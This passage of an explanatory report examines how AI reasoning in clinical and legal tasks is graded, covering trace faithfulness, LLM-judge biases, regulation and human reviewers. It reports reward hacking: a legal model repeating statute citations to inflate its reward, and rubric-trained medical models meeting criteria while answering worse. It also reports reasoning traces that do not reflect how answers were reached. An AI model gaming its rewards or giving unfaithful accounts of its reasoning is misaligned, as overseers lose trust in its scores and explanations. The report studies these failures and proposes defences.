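| Trace does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% is too harsh as Xu and colleagues' main measure of reasoning disconnected from the evidence. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, and a trace may reasonably leave out an edit that doesn't affect the answer. In the 16.6%, the answer changed and the trace didn't mention the new fact. This looks worse, but many of these changes may be random, because the models changed their answers about as often after harmless edits.

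Two further tests support the study's conclusion. Deleting or altering steps in the trace hardly affected accuracy in most models, and the open models generally did no better with a trace than without one. Most of these models were small, however, and the exam questions often test recall. A model that can recall the right drug doesn't need to reason its way to the answer, but a stronger model may depend on its written steps in a difficult case.

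*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested proprietary models on 100 medical exam questions by blanking out one step of their explanations at a time. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) report in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, and that these corrected a wrong answer about as often as they spoiled a right one. The test can't distinguish a useless step from one whose content appears elsewhere. If an explanation gives the kidney patient's baseline creatinine twice, removing either mention won't change the answer, even if the model relied on that value.

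Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it doesn't produce the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what does. A decorative trace can still be a correct argument that a doctor can check, but it is weak evidence about how the model will handle another patient.

### When users see only a summary

Many providers show users only a summary of the trace, or nothing. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of what the trace contains. Either way, a reader who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

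When graders apply a step criterion to a summary of the model's reasoning, they grade only the summary. If the summary doesn't mention the patient's baseline creatinine, they can't tell whether the model ignored it or the summary left it out. The summary may also omit a false rule that the model used. This mainly affects hospitals, courts and outside researchers, because the developer can still grade the full trace.

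Outsiders also can't run some of the tests described above. Han and colleagues found that proprietary systems often block edits to the trace. When the researchers put the flawed argument in an ordinary message instead, models often treated it as the user's opinion. Even without access to the trace, outsiders can still change the facts of a case and compare the answers.

### Complete answers with little substance

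An answer can be shallow even when its reasoning is faithful. GPT-5.4 went through every step of the free-expression test in the *Tergek* case but missed the practical point that persuaded the European Court. Jiang and colleagues describe similar results on ExpertLongBench, a test of expert writing in nine fields. Models covered more than two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy, and the best model's F1 score was 33.4 out of 100.

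Another study in their review, by Ismail and colleagues, tested models on five difficult clinical scenarios with 184 criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential for safety. A score that weighted every criterion equally would have hidden much of the danger.

A confident tone can also make an answer look better than it is. In 1,200 clinical documents, models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time, according to a study that Jiang and colleagues cite. Some turned a "possible" finding into a definite one. For the kidney patient, "contrast dye may have caused the injury" and "contrast dye caused the injury" would both meet the criterion "names contrast dye as a cause". The criterion would distinguish them only if it required the answer's certainty to match the evidence.

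Experienced lawyers may notice differences in quality that a rubric misses. For 30 legal tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) had practising attorneys assess AI-written answers at three intended levels of quality. Their rankings matched the intended order much more closely when they compared answers in pairs (average rank correlation of 0.908) than when they scored them with rubrics (0.150).

This is a serious result for anyone who relies on rubrics, but the test favoured comparison. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, points out that the researchers had used prompts to vary the quality of the answers, which made them better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers often differ in which issues they address, and a rubric is useful for recording that. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers either. On US law exams, an LLM judge that used a rubric to compare answers did as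 well as one that scored each answer separately.

### Biases of LLM judges

LLM judges add errors of their own. *SoK* reports that when they compare two answers, their verdict can depend on the order and length of the answers. Chen and colleagues list further biases, including sensitivity to the order of the criteria and to small changes in their wording. Some biases come from the prompt and others from the judge, such as a preference for its own model's answers, so changing only one of the two won't remove them all.

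A rubric can make judging worse, because a judge who focuses on the listed points may overlook everything else. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of judging from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another study, human-written rubrics did much better than machine-written ones.

A judge model can be consistent and still biased. In Jiang and colleagues' audit of 21 judge models and about half a million judgments, some judges gave very stable results on repeated runs while strongly favouring answers in a particular position. Percent agreement was also 33 to 41 points higher than kappa. A developer can test for position bias by swapping the two answers, and for length bias by adding text that contributes nothing.

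### When criteria become training targets

In November, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, showed how a model can exploit a step criterion during training. Their example was a reward for citing genuine Chinese statutes:

citation reward = genuine statute citations ÷ all statute citations

Suppose a model's reward is the share of its citations that are genuine, and it cites three statutes, one of them invented. The reward is 2/3, or 0.67. If the model repeats one of the genuine citations seven more times, nine of its ten citations are genuine and the reward rises to 0.90, even though the answer still cites the invented statute and adds no new law.

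Hu and colleagues started from a model that had learned by imitating worked examples. They then trained it with the main rewards for correct results plus this citation reward, which they either kept throughout or withdrew when it stopped helping:

| Training | Score for applying the right statutes | Citation reward | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 |
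| Citation reward kept | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 |
| Citation reward withdrawn | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 |

When the citation reward stayed in place throughout training, the model learned to repeat itself. It mentioned each correct and relevant statute 4.87 times on average, up from 1.21, but hardly improved at choosing the right statutes. A supervisor who looked only at the citation reward would have thought training was going very well.

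The full method uses six such auxiliary rewards, including ones for format, formal style and whether the cited statutes support the conclusion. It activates one at a time and regularly tests the model on separate cases. If the best score has barely improved over several tests, it drops the reward, restores the best version of the model and moves on to the next. On the main benchmark, this method scored 0.779, compared with 0.768 for training on the main rewards alone and 0.767 for using all six auxiliary rewards at once.

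These gains are small. The method also needs cases with known answers to detect when a reward has stopped helping, so it would be hard to use for open questions, where developers most need step criteria. It limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't fix the reward. A corrected reward that counted each statute only once would have removed the incentive to repeat citations.

Training on medical rubrics has made answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model for clinical consultations with a reward that added up points for each criterion. The model's coverage rose by five points, but the appropriateness of its answers fell by 28, to less than half the untrained model's level. Two LLM judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. allenlimd had criticised this kind of additive scoring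 for rewarding long lists.

More accurate grading doesn't solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a strong judge to train a medical model, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare it with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model had met the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out, which can include relevance, conciseness and factual precision. Doctors might have ranked the answers differently, but these judges' verdict depended heavily on the rubric.

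By contrast, the legal model trained on LEGIT's issue trees learned to leave out difficult issues. Whether a model adds too much or leaves too much out depends on whether extra content is penalized.

### What can developers do?

One remedy is to vary the criteria during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step so that a model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. The model still trains on all the criteria eventually, so a developer could go further and reserve some only for tests. If scores rise on the training criteria but not on the reserved ones, the model has probably tailored its answers to the training criteria.

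*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the problem by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers. The gap between the two judges' scores shows how far the model has adapted to the training judge's mistakes. But if both judges use the same incomplete rubric, they can miss the same fault. The medical results suggest adding a comparison without any rubric.

Another approach, used by GUIDER, rewards good steps only when the final answer is right, so a polished argument for the wrong treatment gets no reward. This requires a known answer. It can also reward wrong steps in a successful attempt, and it gives no credit for sound steps in a failed one. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 mathematical solutions by a small model and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the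 steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

They therefore scored each step separately and used the scores to add a limited amount to the reward for the final answer. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% when one rubric score covered the whole solution. The share of solutions stuck in repetitive loops was 26.5%, compared with 48.1% under whole-solution scoring. The paper attributes the looping to whole-solution rewards, but the untrained model looped even more often, at 56.8%. Those rewards more clearly increased phrases of self-correction, which rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per solution. Step-level scoring reduced this to 14.8.

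Changing the facts of a case tests the reasoning more directly. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rests on the idea that someone who reads a model's reasoning should be able to predict its answer to a related question. If a developer changes the kidney patient's baseline creatinine to 1.6, a model that really compares the two values will drop the diagnosis, while one that uses the false rule will still make it. In the dispute over the bicycle saddle, a developer could reduce Anna's six weeks with the dog to one afternoon.

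The change has to matter, and many of the edits by Xu and colleagues did not. MamaBench, another test in the review by Jiang and colleagues, contains 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children in which one clinical detail changes the correct diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues warn that even a model that gets both answers right may have used a different rule from the one it stated. Testing more variations can rule out more of these other rules, but never all of them.

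The last option is to grade the written justification on its own terms, much as an appeal court reads a judge's reasons. Jiang and colleagues limit their review to "expressed" clinical reasoning and treat faithfulness as a separate question that requires experiments. A grader can then mark a false rule wrong without knowing whether the model used it. This approach doesn't prevent shallow answers or gaming, because a model can learn to write what graders like.

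## Who would apply step criteria when AI is used on real cases?

Existing rules mostly leave professionals to check the AI output they use. Several require that someone be able to review the output, or that someone sign for it, but few specify which steps to check. Experiments with doctors and law students suggest that these reviewers catch some errors but miss many.

### Medical software in the United States

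The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions for exemption is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how developers can meet this condition. The current version is dated January 29.

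The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's method, data and testing in plain language. The software should also show how a recommendation follows from the patient's data and flag missing information. For the kidney patient, it might display her baseline creatinine, the new reading and the guideline's definition of acute kidney injury. A doctor could then notice if the software used a false rule, such as diagnosing acute kidney injury from any creatinine above 1.3.

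This condition lets the doctor check the steps but does not require it. It also works only if the displayed basis is the real one, and a language model's written reasoning may not show how it actually reached its answer.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the FDA thinks clinicians would have too little time to review its reasons. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical. A tool that looks for kidney injury in the two days after a scan could be classified either way.

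### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. When an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

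Neither article requires anyone to check each step. An overseer could satisfy Article 14 by judging only the result, and an explanation under Article 86 comes after the decision, and only if the person asks for one.

Article 86 also leaves out most medical diagnosis. Diagnostic software is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, but the article covers a separate list of uses. That list includes systems that help judges apply the law to facts, so Carla might be entitled to an explanation if a judge used one to reject her claim for the bicycle saddle. The list does not include research tools for lawyers.

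The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the law took effect on July 27. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. These dates also apply to Article 14. It is less clear whether they apply to Article 86, which is in a separate chapter with an original date of August 2, 2026 but depends on the postponed chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

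### Lawyers and engineers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises lawyers to understand the capabilities and limits of their AI tools and to verify the output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. It allows less checking of a tool designed for legal work if the lawyer's experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. An article in the National Law Review calls this advice wrong. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes a case that supports the criticism, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialist legal tool. One brief doesn't show how often such tools fail, but it shows that being designed for legal work is a poor reason to leave a tool's output unchecked.

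Courts have mostly enforced one step criterion, that the cited case must exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on six invented cases. Ehrlich (2026), in *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, writes that American courts have since sanctioned dozens of lawyers for the same failure. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a database that lists 2,293 incidents of invented material.

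A lawyer can find an invented case by looking it up. As Williams points out, an omission is much harder to find because nothing in the document indicates what is missing. A lawyer may have to repeat the research to discover that the AI has overlooked a controlling precedent. Doctors have the same difficulty with AI-drafted notes, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations.

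Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers comes closest to requiring a check of steps. Its *Calculation models* advises engineers to treat a language model's work like a recent graduate's. The checking engineer should know how to do the calculation and confirm that the model followed the process correctly. A qualified human must take responsibility for the check. For complex designs that require an independent check, the checker should not use the designer's language model or any tool built on the same one, because both could miss the same error.

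Some of the Institution's reasons are out of date. It says language models can't calculate reliably, citing an answer GPT-4 wrote in June 2025, but the best models that Gull and colleagues tested rarely got an engineering problem wrong. The case for an independent checker is stronger, since even a model that calculates perfectly will approve the beam if nobody tells it the room will hold files.

### Do reviewers notice the errors?

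Of the three professions, only medicine appears to have a recent controlled trial in which reviewers received AI output containing planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

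| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained an error, so the gap on those cases was probably about 28 points. Some of this gap may be because good advice helped the other doctors. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

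Experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system but saw no reasoning that they could check. When the system suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

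Showing the reasoning might make errors easier to spot. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases, using errors that GPT-4 itself had made. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

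Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists recognise wrong advice, but their figures support this only in comparison with a third format, a list of five possible diagnoses. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the steps and 30.6% with the brief format. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which may account for part of the gain.

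The study also contains some evidence on right answers reached through wrong steps. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. They may have noticed the faulty explanations and still accepted the diagnosis because the scan supported it. Nobody had asked them to mark the steps, so the study didn't measure how many errors they would have found if they had been looking.

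In the closest legal study, people did check one requirement at a time, though the study used an AI system's natural errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt claims that defendants had not contested and decided whether each claim met seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. Half of the students also saw an AI recommendation for each part of a requirement, with quotations from the file.

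Students with the AI's help were right about 94% of the time and took about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with about 88% and 49 seconds for students without it. But the AI alone was right about 93% of the time. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of its mistakes. If so, they must also have overruled it on many points where it was right, because otherwise their accuracy with its help would have been higher.

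The students without AI also did surprisingly well, rejecting 8 of 11 claims with defects serious enough to block a judgment. The Los Angeles court had granted all 92 real requests in a random sample, including six with such defects. The students had more time than court staff, but they also had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Step criteria may therefore improve human review even without AI.

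### The cost of checking every step

The Los Angeles court receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, or 2,000 hours in total. The research assistants who applied the detailed guidelines for Worledge and colleagues took 14.1 minutes per case. At that speed, the court would need about 7,050 hours.

One way to save time is to have people check only the high-risk steps. Suppose a hospital's AI system writes 200 assessments a day with ten steps each, and two of the ten are high-risk, such as ruling out dehydration or stopping a drug. A reviewer takes two minutes to read the file and 40 seconds to check a step, slightly longer than the assisted law students took per requirement. Suppose also that 2% of all steps are wrong and that reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the steps they check. The daily totals are then:

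| | Check every step | Check high-risk steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 6.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Checking steps | 22.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Total time | 28.9 hours | 11.1 hours |
| High-risk errors missed | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Other errors missed | 9.6 | 32 |

Selective checking saves 17.8 hours a day, or 62%. It saves less than 80% because the reviewer still has to read every file.

Under these assumptions, checking every step takes 520 seconds per patient. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors without AI took an average of 565 seconds to work through a case. A hospital that checked every step might therefore save almost no time by using AI.

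Selective checking is safe only if the hospital has identified the right steps. A false definition of kidney injury looks like routine background knowledge, and the assumed floor load in the beam calculation also looked routine. The hospital could test its choice by also checking a random 5% of the low-risk steps in files that reviewers have already opened. This would add 80 steps a day and take just under an hour. If reviewers kept finding dangerous errors in one kind of step, they could start checking every step of that kind.

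### Who should write the criteria?

Developers know how their models fail and can revise a criterion quickly, but they have an interest in criteria that their own products pass. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, proposes that computing researchers measure how often tools fail at particular legal tasks, and that the courts, lawyers and others who use the tools decide what failure rate is acceptable. Williams argues that lawyers and legal aid groups are currently officially advised to test tools themselves, although they often lack the means.

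Regulators can make criteria compulsory and are accountable to the public, but that doesn't guarantee an open process. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued its January revision without seeking public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size. The EU has left much of the detail to standards bodies. Danish Standards says the high-risk rules were postponed partly to give companies access to the necessary standards first.

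Insurers have data on expensive mistakes and can reward safer practice with lower premiums. There is a precedent in anaesthesia, where Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients in the 1980s, after their shared insurer found that anaesthetic accidents were unusually costly. However, a malpractice insurer pays when a doctor misses a disease and seldom when one orders a useless test, so its criteria could encourage the excessive testing that some medical rubrics already reward.

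Professional bodies have the strongest claim to write the criteria, because most of the disputed questions are about medicine, law or engineering. But they can be slow and may protect their members, so someone else should test whether graders can apply the criteria and whether the criteria catch dangerous errors. The Los Angeles project is a good small-scale model. Judges, court attorneys and legal academics wrote the guidelines from the statute, and the researchers then measured how well people agreed when using them. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements for which they could calculate it, well above the figure for physicians applying HealthBench's criteria. The task was easier, though, since the statute already listed most of what to check.

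### Would a published criterion count in court?

Courts would probably treat a published step criterion as evidence of the proper professional standard, but not as a conclusive test. American courts often let expert witnesses rely on clinical guidelines, but departing from a guideline does not by itself prove negligence. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, breaking a rule may likewise be evidence that a lawyer fell below the proper standard, but it does not automatically give the client a claim. In England, a doctor could cite compliance with a published criterion as evidence of responsible practice under *Bolam*, but one who had not complied could still point to another responsible body of opinion.

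Following a criterion wouldn't always protect a professional either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

Fear of lawsuits could discourage hospitals from writing precise criteria or keeping records of their checks. If a patient died after an error in a step classed as low-risk, the family's lawyer could use the hospital's own records to show that nobody had checked that step. Jurors would already know that the patient had died, so they would be prone to outcome bias.

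In the 1990s Maine tried to reassure doctors in a few specialties by letting them use approved guidelines in their defence, while barring patients from using the guidelines against them. A similar law for step criteria might persuade hospitals to adopt them, but it would deny injured patients evidence that could help their cases.

A less one-sided precaution is to state the purpose of each criterion. "Explains why at least two alternative diagnoses are less likely" may be a sensible target for training a model, but if it were a legal minimum, a specialist who correctly wrote "contrast nephropathy" and nothing more would fail it. Courts could disregard the stated purpose, but an expert witness would at least have grounds to object when a lawyer presented a training target as the standard of care.
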